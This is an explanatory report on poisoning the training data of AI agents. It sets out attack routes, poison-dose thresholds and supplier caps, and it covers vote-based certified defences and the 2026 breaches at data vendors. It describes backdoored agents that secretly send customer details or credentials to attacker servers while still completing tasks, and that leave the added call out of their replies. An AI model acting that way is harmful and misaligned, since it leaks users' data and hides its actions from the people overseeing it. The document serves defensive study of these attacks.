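# Where training data for AI agents can be poisoned, and which defences fit each stage

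## How agents are trained on recorded interactions, and what poisoning means

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it receives an observation (the text of a web page, a database record, a customer's message), chooses an action such as a click or a tool call, sees the result, and continues until the task ends. Developers teach models to do this largely by training them on recordings of earlier attempts, made by people and, increasingly, by other models. Websites, data vendors, annotators, public repositories and automatic filters all affect those recordings before training starts. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Potential attackers differ in what data they can write and how many stages it must pass through to reach the model, so the defences differ too.

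### Agents and traces

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, divide an agent into a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code: it assembles the prompt, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, keeps track of state and hands the results back. On its own the model only produces text. Text becomes a refund or a deleted file because the harness executes it.

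The usual way to describe the model's part is as a policy, written π: a rule that takes an observation o and gives a probability to each possible action a. A trace is the record of one attempt at a task. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write it as a sequence of observation-action pairs,

τ = {(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (oₙ, aₙ)},

where n is the number of steps. In a customer-service chat, o₁ might be a request to change an address, a₁ a tool call that looks up the account, o₂ the account record, and a₂ a question back to the customer.

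A trace and a training example are different units, so a poisoning rate depends on which one is counted. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), 2,322 successful traces yielded 16,353 observation-action pairs, about seven per trace, and each pair became one training example. Corrupting a single step in one per cent of those traces would have affected about 0.14 per cent of the examples. Boisvert and colleagues count in traces for their customer-service experiments and in pairs for their web-browsing ones.

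### From a base model to a trained agent

An online shop might want an agent to handle cancellations, returns and changes of address. The details of this example come from an experiment that Boisvert and colleagues, led from the software company ServiceNow, ran on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The shop would start with a base model, which another company has already trained on a large body of text. In the experiment, this is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Without further training, it completes about 23 per cent of 115 test tasks.

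The shop therefore needs traces to train its small model. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, attempts each of 500 practice tasks ten times while GPT-4o plays the customer. The shop keeps only the successful attempts, which leaves 4,000 traces. It trains the small model on nine-tenths of them and uses the rest to check progress. The trained model completes about 42 per cent of the test tasks. A gain of that size explains why developers want traces so much, and why they will accept them from other people.

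The strong model that generates the traces is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Teachers have become popular because collecting human demonstrations is slow. In *Fara-1.5*, a Microsoft project to train web-browsing agents, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe human demonstrations as too expensive and slow to collect, and say their previous automatic pipeline cost roughly one dollar per task. Some companies have turned to their own staff for demonstrations. Meta recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to show models how people use menus and shortcuts, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could open the recordings. Meta has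 not disclosed whether it trained any model on them.

The Fara-1.5 pipeline is a good example of current automatic collection. A model reads a summary of a website and generates plausible tasks for it. An agent built on GPT-5.4 then attempts each task, while another model acts as the user and answers the agent's questions. Some tasks run on live websites drawn from a large index of public addresses. For tasks that require a login or can't be undone, a coding agent built six sandboxed imitations of services such as email and calendars, working from recordings of people using the originals and several rounds of human corrections. *WebSTAR* (2025) uses much the same method on live sites, with an OpenAI agent as the teacher. Whatever the teacher reads on a page is recorded in the trace as an observation, so whoever wrote the page has contributed to the training data. If the page also steers the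 teacher into a harmful action, the result is environment poisoning.

Labs can also buy training tasks, the software environments in which agents practise and the scoring rubrics from a single supplier. Mercor, the best-known vendor in this market, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to work with AI companies. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its customers. Mercor's experts write tasks and the rubrics used to judge whether a model did them, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). Deeptune, which Mercor has acquired, builds working replicas of business software for agents to practise in. By November 2026, Mercor had reached a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive,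 Foody (2026), wrote that its network had more than five million experts and that its replicas covered hundreds of applications.

Public datasets cost less. *UniToolCall* (2026) merges ten existing collections of tool-use data with newly generated examples into one training set, so anyone who trains on it depends on how careful ten different teams were. Users' sessions are another source. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Those were chats, but a company that runs an agent can record the agent's sessions the same way.

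**Labelling and filtering.** Raw traces are messy, so a person or a model has to judge them. A label may mark a trace as a success or a failure, give it a score, or record that one output is better than another (a preference label). Models now do much of this work. In the *Structured Distillation* study, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the tasks, attempted them and judged the attempts. Awadallah and colleagues train only on traces that pass three separate checks for correctness, efficiency, and whether the agent stopped to consult the user where it should have.

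*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which studies AI agents that build training sets for other models, describes cruder filters. These agents commonly keep successful traces, limit length, remove duplicate prompts and discard traces that loop. These steps test for quality, not sabotage, so a corrupted trace that is short, original and successful would pass.

Developers may also have sound engineering reasons to use a weak filter or none. For agents that work in a command line, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) found that training on all the synthetic-task traces gave significantly better results than training on the successful ones alone. Strict filtering had removed more than half of the data. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a success-only filter can also remove the failed installations and abandoned repairs from which a model learns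 to recover.

**Finetuning and reinforcement learning.** Supervised finetuning trains the student to predict the teacher's next action, and often the reasoning that came with it, from the current observation and the history so far. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) describes this for web agents. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase the sum of log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) over all the recorded pairs, which makes each recorded action more probable after the observation that preceded it. The formula has no term for whether the action was a good idea, so if the shop's 4,000 traces include some in which the agent sends a customer's details to a stranger, finetuning makes that more probable too, in the circumstances the traces depict.

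Reinforcement learning often follows. The model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is trained to favour the behaviour that scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as running software tests or comparing a database with its expected state. In other forms, it comes from preference labels. Because the model produces its own traces, an outsider would have to tamper with the tasks, the practice environment or the scoring to poison the training.

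### Backdoors, and how to measure them

The most studied aim of poisoning is a backdoor: learned behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular trigger and otherwise lies dormant. The trigger is the text or circumstance in the agent's input that activates it. Boisvert and colleagues define the policy that results. Let π⋆ be the normal policy, which does what the user asked, π† a malicious one, and t the trigger. After training on poisoned data, the agent's policy π′ is

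π′(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π′(o) = π⋆(o) if it does not.

The agent does its job properly unless an input contains the trigger, in which case it does what the attacker chose. The same weights produce both behaviours, so there is no separate malicious program to find, and a test that never includes the trigger exercises only the normal behaviour.

The definition simplifies in two ways. A real model chooses actions with some probability, so a backdoor may work on most triggered inputs and fail on others. Also, "contains t" suggests a fixed phrase, but the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that consist of a long template, a topic or a change of language, and recommends treating a trigger as a pattern of conditions. For the shop's agent, the trigger might be a phrase in an order note or any order for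 a certain kind of product.

Three numbers recur in the experiments:

- The *poison rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has corrupted. In the shop's case, a rate of 5 per cent means 200 poisoned traces for a set of 4,000.
- The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered tests in which the agent performs the attacker's action. Boisvert and colleagues count a success only when the agent sends the data to the address that the attacker picked.
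- The *task success rate* is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly.

An attack is stealthy when the last two are both high, because the agent then serves the attacker and still looks useful to its owner. The attack success rate measures how reliably the backdoor works once the trigger is present. It does not measure how often a real customer's session would include the trigger, which depends on where the attacker can place text after the agent goes into service.

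**Backdoors and general degradation.** Finetuning can also make a model worse in general. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a broad departure from the model's original safety behaviour that needs no trigger, such as refusing too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones. Drift can happen without an attacker. In their experiments, benign finetuning examples sometimes weakened a model's safety training. Suppose the shop's agent begins to grant refunds outside the returns policy. A routine test will catch this if the agent has drifted and does it for everyone, but not if it has a backdoor and does it only for orders that contain a certain phrase. Li and colleagues point out that one attack can cause both problems. An attacker who only wants to spoil a competitor's product may be satisfied with general degradation.

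**Poisoned training data and poisoned memory.** Many agents consult notes from earlier sessions or search a library of documents for relevant passages while they work. An attacker can corrupt these notes or documents without touching the training data. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, puts poisoned memory and retrieval in one class and backdoors in another. Li and colleagues' survey excludes attacks that do not change the model's weights.

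Poisoned help articles and poisoned training traces require different repairs. If someone adds a false returns policy to the shop's help articles, the agent will follow it until the shop deletes the article. A poisoned trace changes the model's weights during training, so deleting the trace afterwards does not fix a model already in service. A false article can also poison the model if the shop records sessions in which its agent followed the article and then uses them as training data.

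### What each outsider can write

Boisvert and colleagues study three ways to attack an agent through its training: supplying poisoned traces, publishing a model with a backdoor, and planting content where a teacher will come across it. Li and colleagues instead sort attackers by access, and include people who publish adapters (small files of add-on weights) and people who can only upload examples to a finetuning service. A somewhat finer division, by what each outsider can write, is useful for the shop and its 4,000 traces.

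| What the outsider can write | Who that might be for the shop | What must happen before the agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the environment | A seller who writes product descriptions, a customer who fills in an address field, the provider of a tool | The teacher reads the text and acts on it, and the trace gets through the filters |
| Tasks and the checks that score them | A vendor or contractor who writes practice requests and rubrics | A model attempts the task, and the check rewards the wrong behaviour |
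| Whole traces | A data vendor, or a contributor to a public dataset | The shop adds the traces to its training set |
| Labels | An annotator, a user who rates answers, whoever can influence a judging model | The label changes which traces the shop keeps or which outputs it rewards |
| Pretraining text or model weights | Anyone who publishes on the web; anyone who uploads a model or an adapter | A developer trains on the text, or the shop downloads the weights, and the behaviour survives finetuning |
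| The pipeline's software | The maintainer of a code library, or an intruder who has taken it over | The shop installs the code, which can then alter any of the other items |

Routes that give an attacker more control over the training data tend to be harder to access. A customer who types into an address field needs only an account with the shop, but has to get a teacher to misbehave and then hope that the filters keep the result. A vendor of whole traces can write the exact observation and action, but needs a contract or a dataset that people want to download. Software is easy to overlook, since a company may never have thought of a library's maintainers as suppliers of data. But it is a real route into such companies. Lazarus reports that the hackers who stole an estimated four terabytes from Mercor in March 2026 got in through a weakness in an open-source library.

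None of these outsiders needs to see the model's weights or know how the shop runs its training. Boisvert and colleagues assume only that the attacker knows what the agent's observations look like and which actions the harness accepts. The attacker needs this knowledge because a trace full of tool calls that the harness cannot parse would teach the student to produce errors. For agents built on public frameworks, the attacker can find this information in the documentation.

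### Why agents raise the stakes

A person has to read a poisoned chatbot's output and act on it, but an agent's harness executes the output immediately. Truong-Le and colleagues distinguish agents from plain language models by the side effects agents have outside the model, such as running commands, changing files, installing software and sending data to outside servers. In the shop experiments, the malicious action was a tool call that sent a customer's personal details to a server the attacker controlled. The agent could then complete the request, so the customer would get the refund, the shop would log a success, and a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would find nothing to investigate.

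The problem is worse because a few base models and data suppliers serve many products. Boisvert and colleagues argue that one compromised model or collection pipeline could spread a backdoor to thousands of deployed agents.

Harmful actions are also hard to recognise one at a time. Suppose the shop's agent calls a tool that sends a name, a street address and an order number to an outside server. The call is correct if the server belongs to the courier and the customer has just asked for a delivery, but it is a leak if the server belongs to someone else. The two calls may differ only in a web address that the reviewer has never seen before. Retail work routinely involves personal data, so its presence in a call is weak evidence of a leak.

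The same difficulty arises without an attacker. Awadallah and colleagues had to teach their agent when to press the final button on a booking or a form. They distinguish eight situations, according to whether the user has given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. Pressing the button straight away is right in some of these situations and wrong in others, though the click is identical. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a defence has to weigh the user's goal and the whole history of the interaction. This takes much more work than scanning single actions, and even then the reviewer must know which servers the courier uses.

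## Corrupted traces in supplied datasets, and how few are enough

Direct trace poisoning is an attack in which a data vendor, or a contributor to a public dataset, supplies finished traces to a developer and corrupts some of them. Boisvert and colleagues write a poisoned trace as

τ† = {(o₁, a₁), …, (o†, a†), …, (oₙ, aₙ)}.

The observation o† contains the trigger, and a† is the malicious action. Every other step is part of a normal, competent attempt at the task. Finetuning teaches a† like any other recorded action, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the training code or fool a teacher. According to Li and colleagues, most research on finetuning attacks assumes an attacker with this kind of access to the training data.

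Early experiments on agents date from 2024. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues) made agents use their tools to carry out operations the attacker chose. According to *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), *Watch Out for Your Agents!* (Yang, Bi and colleagues) altered an agent's intermediate actions but left its final answer intact. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article about coding agents, discusses how poisoned datasets can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. A company that buys traces also needs to know how many bad ones are enough for an attack to work.

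### The number of traces that plants a backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues measured how few poisoned traces are enough to corrupt the shop's customer-service agent by adding them to the 4,000 clean ones. In each poisoned trace, harmless-looking text appears among the customer's details, and the agent immediately leaks those details before finishing the request. They finetuned the model on the mixture and ran each experiment three times.

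Forty poisoned traces (1 per cent) had no effect. Eighty gave an attack success rate of 1.02 per cent, and 100 gave 97.13 per cent. If the shop had tested its agent after buying 80 bad traces, even a test that included the trigger would have given little warning that 20 more would make the backdoor work nearly every time.

A second set of experiments used WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on imitation websites. The training data was a public collection of 45,000 observation-action pairs. Each poisoned pair was a copy of a clean one, with an element added to the page that the agent can read but a person can't see, and the action replaced with a call that sends the user's goal to a remote server. The smallest number of poisoned pairs that had any effect was 225, or 0.5 per cent of the data. With 454 pairs, the attack success rate was 99.1 per cent.

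These thresholds are approximate, because an attack's success also depends on chance. *SilentCall* includes four training runs that differed only in random seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found similar variation with far fewer poisoned examples. Mean attack success rose from 31 per cent with 15 poisoned examples to above 90 per cent by 24. Around 22 examples, some random selections produced an effective backdoor and others didn't. It would therefore be unwise to treat 80 traces as a safe number for the shop, even with the same model and tasks.

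The wording of the trigger also affects how much poisoned data an attacker needs. On WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues compared a natural-language trigger with one made of random-looking tokens, both about 100 tokens long. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the natural-language trigger worked 98.2 per cent of the time and the random one 8.4 per cent. Raising the rate to 25 per cent brought the random trigger up to 59 per cent, but task success fell from 21.6 to 11.4 per cent. This makes defence harder, because the trigger that blends into a page better also takes fewer poisoned traces to teach.

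Larger models gave no protection. With 200 poisoned traces in the customer-service setting, Boisvert and colleagues obtained these results for four sizes of Qwen-2.5:

| Model size (parameters) | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The smallest model was the hardest to backdoor and also performed worst on its tasks, possibly because it learned everything in the traces less well, including the attack. Four models from one family are too few to establish a general rule. In their own tests of finetuning attacks, Li and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size.

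### Why good task performance does not reveal the poison

In the poisoned traces, an agent leaks the data and then completes the task, and the student model learns to do both. With 200 poisoned traces, the 7-billion-parameter model completed about 35 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 23 per cent before any training. A company that looked only at these completion rates would probably order more data from the same vendor.

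Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned models match clean ones in task success. That seems slightly overstated here, because the same model reached about 42 per cent when trained on clean traces. With so few test tasks, each figure is uncertain by two or three points, so part of the gap may be noise. Even if the gap is real, the shop could detect it only by training a second model on traces it knew to be clean, and if it had enough of those it would not need the vendor.

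The agent's messages to the customer are no more informative. Pallakonda and colleagues finetuned agents on pairs of software-engineering conversations that were identical except for the trigger and one added tool call, which uploaded the user's credentials. Nobody instructed the model to hide the upload, but the agent's next message in each poisoned conversation was copied from the clean version, so it never mentioned the added call. The finetuned agents never mentioned the call either when the researchers took their most probable outputs. A model without this finetuning that saw the same call in its context mentioned it in more than 90 per cent of its responses. The poisoned agents also made the legitimate call alongside the malicious one at least 95 per cent of the time, so the user still got what they asked for.

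An attack that interferes with the task is easier to notice. Boisvert and colleagues tried one on WebArena in which the trigger sent the agent to a website the attacker had chosen. With a poison rate of 5 per cent, the attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and task success dropped to 5 per cent. Customers would complain, but only about sessions that contained the trigger, and a shop with thousands of sessions a day might put a few failures down to ordinary unreliability.

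Success rates therefore don't help the shop much in deciding whom to trust. Boisvert and colleagues screened the traces with four guardrail models, and each missed more than 90% of the poisoned ones. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks didn't remove the backdoor either. The shop could instead limit how much any outsider contributes. The right limit depends on whether an attacker needs a certain number of traces or a certain percentage of the dataset.

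### Count or percentage

Suppose the shop grows and trains its next agent on 40,000 traces. If a backdoor needs 2.5 per cent of the data, an attacker must now supply 1,000 poisoned traces, ten times as many as before. If it needs only 100 traces whatever the size of the dataset, the extra data doesn't make the attack harder, and may make it easier because a larger dataset usually has more suppliers.

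The strongest evidence that poisoning takes a roughly fixed number of documents, whatever the model's size, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 100 documents failed and 250 worked, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

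The same pattern appeared in finetuning, which is closer to the shop's situation. Souly and colleagues finetuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, attack success passed 80 per cent between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also fitted a formula in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By that formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds about five poisoned examples, but they caution that other formulas would fit the data about as well. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests, likewise found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000.

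Large amounts of clean data fail to dilute the poison, probably because most clean examples don't contain the trigger and so do little to change the model's response to it. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of successive training updates that include poison. In keeping with this, more poisoned examples were needed when they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90. The number is therefore "near-constant" as the dataset grows only if the model, the training settings and the target behaviour are held fixed.

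Souly and colleagues did not test agents, and left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poison. Boisvert and colleagues present their thresholds as an echo of the earlier result, but their experiments can't show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their percentage. On each benchmark they kept the clean data fixed and changed the amount of poison, so the number and the percentage rose together. The web agent needed more poisoned examples than the customer-service agent but a smaller percentage. This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because one experiment counts whole traces and the other single steps, and the tasks and triggers also differ.

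Pallakonda and colleagues trained a tool-calling agent 161 times, varying the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations met that standard, even when those conversations made up nearly half the data. Installation became common from about 1,000. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the percentage of conversations that were poisoned. This is the best evidence available for agents, but it is weaker evidence about very large datasets because the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four, compared with a hundred in the finetuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

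| Experiment | Range of clean data | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 20-fold and more | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Souly and colleagues, finetuning GPT-3.5-turbo | 100-fold | – | 50 to 90 examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | fixed | 80 traces | 100 traces |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web browsing | fixed | under 225 pairs | 454 pairs |
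| Pallakonda and colleagues, tool calls | 4-fold | under 750 conversations | about 1,000 conversations |

The amount of poisoned data needed differs by a factor of about ten between the two tool-calling experiments in the table, and nobody has isolated the reason. Boisvert and colleagues placed the trigger directly before the malicious action and updated all the model's weights. Pallakonda and colleagues used a date at the start of the conversation as the trigger and trained only a small set of add-on weights. The amount needed also varies with the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which studies backdoors planted through benchmark data, reports at least 99 per cent attack success with 100 poisoned samples in some scenarios, but less than 8 per cent with 200 in others.

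The percentage of poisoned data does matter in two situations. The first is when poisoned conversations outnumber clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean data didn't prevent the backdoor but did keep it hidden. Of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean conversations, 20 performed the malicious action on more than 2 per cent of ordinary requests.

The second is when the attack has no trigger. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used short, innocuous answers written by a teacher model that had been told to love Catholicism, with every reference to the subject filtered out. The models trained on them still picked up the sentiment. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 as with 4,000 in 10,000, so its success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. This fits the explanation above, because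 a general preference can affect any answer, so every clean example weakens it.

The threat to the shop is a triggered leak, so it should plan around the number of corrupted traces. If it were worried about a vendor that wanted to make the shop's agent favour certain brands in every conversation, the percentage would be the better guide.

### Limits on what each source can contribute

If a purchasing department limited each supplier to 5 per cent of the training data, a single bad supplier could still plant a nearly perfect backdoor. For the shop, 5 per cent is 200 traces, which gave 99.7 per cent attack success, and half that number gave 97 per cent. The limit also allows more bad traces as the shop's dataset grows, because 5 per cent of 40,000 traces is 2,000.

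A cap of 40 traces per supplier would match the largest dose that had no effect in the experiment. The shop would then need at least 100 suppliers to fill its 4,000 places, and 1,000 to reach 40,000. This is the main drawback of a strict cap, and it conflicts with a market in which a developer can buy tasks and environments in bulk from one company. The shop would need fewer suppliers if it produced most of its traces itself and bought only the kinds it can't produce, although traces from its own teacher carry other risks.

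The cap only works if the shop can tell suppliers apart. An attacker with three accounts can deliver 120 traces. Two honest vendors may also resell the same public dataset, so that one contributor's traces enter the shop's data twice. The limit should therefore apply to whoever first produced a trace, as well as to the company that sold it. It should also count repeats in the training mix. If the shop includes a supplier's 40 traces three times because they look especially good, the model gets 120 exposures to them, and the shop shouldn't assume the repeats are harmless.

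Even 40 is a guess for any pipeline other than the one Boisvert and colleagues tested. In some other experiments, backdoors appeared at lower doses. The shop could estimate its own threshold by planting a harmless backdoor, such as a particular greeting after a particular phrase, in copies of its dataset at several doses and training a model on each. This would take a dozen or more training runs because the result can vary so much with the seed. The test would cover only the triggers the shop thought to try, so the cap should be well below the lowest dose that worked.

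### Guarantees from splitting the data and voting

A cap reduces the risk without proving anything. Certified defences come with a mathematical bound on how much damage a given amount of poison can do, whatever the attacker writes. The version that is easiest to picture for traces is partition and vote:

1. Assign each trace to one of k groups by a fixed rule that looks only at that trace.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
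3. When the agent is in service, show all k models the same observation and execute the action that gets the most votes.

Each poisoned trace is in one group, so it can affect only one of the k models. Suppose the leading action has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. In the worst case, each of r poisoned traces corrupts a different model and moves its vote from the leader to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

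v₁ − r > v₂ + r, that is, if r < (v₁ − v₂)/2.

Say the shop trains 50 models, and 40 of them vote to look up the customer's order while 10 vote to ask for a postcode. The vote tolerates about 15 poisoned traces, half the difference between the two counts. Fourteen can't change the result, and a fifteenth could at most produce a tie. To make the vote choose a leak that no clean model proposed, the attacker would have to corrupt 21 models.

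The attack that worked on the shop's agent used 100 traces, nearly seven times what this vote can tolerate. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models would guarantee safety against only 24. To cover 100 poisoned traces with the same four-to-one majority, the shop would need about 335 models, each trained on about 12 traces, which is probably too few for any of them to be much use.

The vote may work better in practice than its guarantee suggests. If 100 poisoned traces fall evenly across 50 groups, each model sees two of them among about 80 clean ones, or 2.4 per cent of its data, which is almost the same rate as in the successful attack. Every model could learn the backdoor, making the vote useless, if the outcome depends on the percentage of poisoned traces, but probably none would if it depends on their number, because two are far too few. The experiments on triggered backdoors suggest that the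 number matters, but none of them trained agents on groups this small.

Training fifty models on 80 traces each uses as many traces in total as training one model on 4,000, so the shop's computing bill for training need not rise much. But each model learns from a fiftieth of the data. To give every model 4,000 traces of its own, the shop would have to collect 200,000 and pay for fifty times as much training. After deployment, every click or tool call requires fifty model calls instead of one.

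Voting is also harder to apply to agents because there may be several sensible next steps. Models that disagree only about the order of steps will split the vote and shrink the margin. A customer's session involves many votes, and an attacker needs to win only one, so the closest vote sets the guarantee for the whole session.

A variation that puts all of a supplier's traces in the same group would suit the shop better, because the same arithmetic then applies to suppliers instead of traces. A 40-to-10 vote tolerates 14 bad suppliers, however many traces each one sends. A single supplier with 100 or even 1,000 poisoned traces could corrupt only one of the fifty models. The drawback is that each model learns from a narrow range of suppliers, and the guarantee again depends on whether the shop can recognise one attacker behind several names.

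**Attackers who adapt.** Partition and vote assumes that the shop collects its data once and then trains. But a vendor may deliver new traces every month, test the updated agent and adjust the next batch. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the average damage such an attacker can do in the long run. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned data point with probability ε and a clean one otherwise, and the attacker may choose the poisoned point based on everything that has happened so far.

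Their simplest example is a learner that estimates an average. It updates its estimate θ after each data point z by

θ ← (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of a pull towards zero. If the clean data has mean μ and the attacker always sends the same value z†, the estimate settles on average at ((1 − ε)μ + εz†)/(1 + σ). The attacker has then shifted it by ε(z† − μ)/(1 + σ). A larger σ reduces the shift, but it also shrinks the estimate when there is no attacker, so the learner pays for robustness with accuracy. The damage in this example depends on the percentage of poison, because every clean point pulls the average back. In that respect it is more like a general bias than a triggered leak.

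Bose and colleagues do the calculation for averages and for linear classifiers, which sort data points into two classes with a weighted sum, and leave other kinds of learner to future work. A language model with seven billion weights is very different from both, so a developer that receives new traces every month cannot yet get a useful guarantee from this method.

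## Access through data vendors, public repositories and trace stores

A limit on each supplier's traces works only if those traces reach the training run unchanged. Someone with no contract might break into a vendor, log in as one of its contractors, replace a file in a public dataset, steal a key to the shop's stored traces, or put malicious code into a library that one of these parties installs. The shop would then file poisoned traces under an honest supplier's name. A hundred bad traces were enough in the customer-service experiment, so the intruder would not have to change many.

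Poisoning requires an attacker to change training data, which security engineers call a failure of integrity. Theft alone is a failure of confidentiality and leaves the data unchanged, although the thief may find passwords in it that open other systems. Several companies that handle AI training data suffered break-ins in 2026. In their public accounts, they describe a good deal of theft and some altered software, but none reports that anyone altered training data.

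### What intruders took and changed in 2026

**Mercor.** The Mercor breach came through LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services from many companies. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials. The group then published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. Dholakia and Jaff, in *Security Townhall Updates*, date their publication to 24 March and say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. The malware collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed it.

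Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed responsibility and published samples. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, breaks the four terabytes down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. These account for nearly all the data, but text takes up little space, and the shop's 4,000 traces would probably fit in less than a gigabyte. According to Nolan, reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets are unconfirmed.

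Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated without pausing its projects. In The Next Web's account, the danger is that competitors might learn how a lab selects data, instructs its annotators and plans its training. Neither article mentions altered data, but the malware also collected database and cloud credentials, which often allow someone to change data as well as read it. To rule out tampering, a Mercor customer would need copies or fingerprints of its data from before 24 March. The identity documents could also help someone pose as a contractor and submit work in that person's name, though nobody has reported this.

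Fireworks AI runs and trains models for other companies. On 6 October it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Its first bulletin reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets or training data, according to the timeline in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). On 9 November Fireworks revised this, saying the intruder had reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts. A second break-in had occurred on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

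One of the customers was Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an attacker obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and used it to copy coding-agent traces from a storage bucket. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and Cursor had permission to train on them. This is the closest of the 2026 cases to the shop's situation, because the stolen files were real agent traces that a developer could have used for training. Cursor describes the bucket as read-only, so the key should have allowed only copying.

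The theft still led to tampering in a different system. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, and found more credentials there. On 29 October the attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that served Cursor's extension marketplace. The copies stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received them. Because traces can contain credentials, an attacker who can only read a trace store may be able to gain write access to other systems.

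David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the incidents at Cursor and other Fireworks customers. Fireworks attributes its own breaches to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models. Such a group has little reason to poison traces, but it might pass its access to someone with different aims. Greig cites Google researchers who found that some groups in this trade break in and then hand the access to others.

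On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM. They had started with a key that the company accidentally made public in May and never revoked (Jensen and Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*). Users downloaded the package about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, according to the security company Wiz (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

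In this case the attackers certainly altered software. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Developers commonly use Python to clean, filter and format traces. If the shop had installed the bad version on the machine that does this work, the attackers could have changed traces there before anyone checked them.

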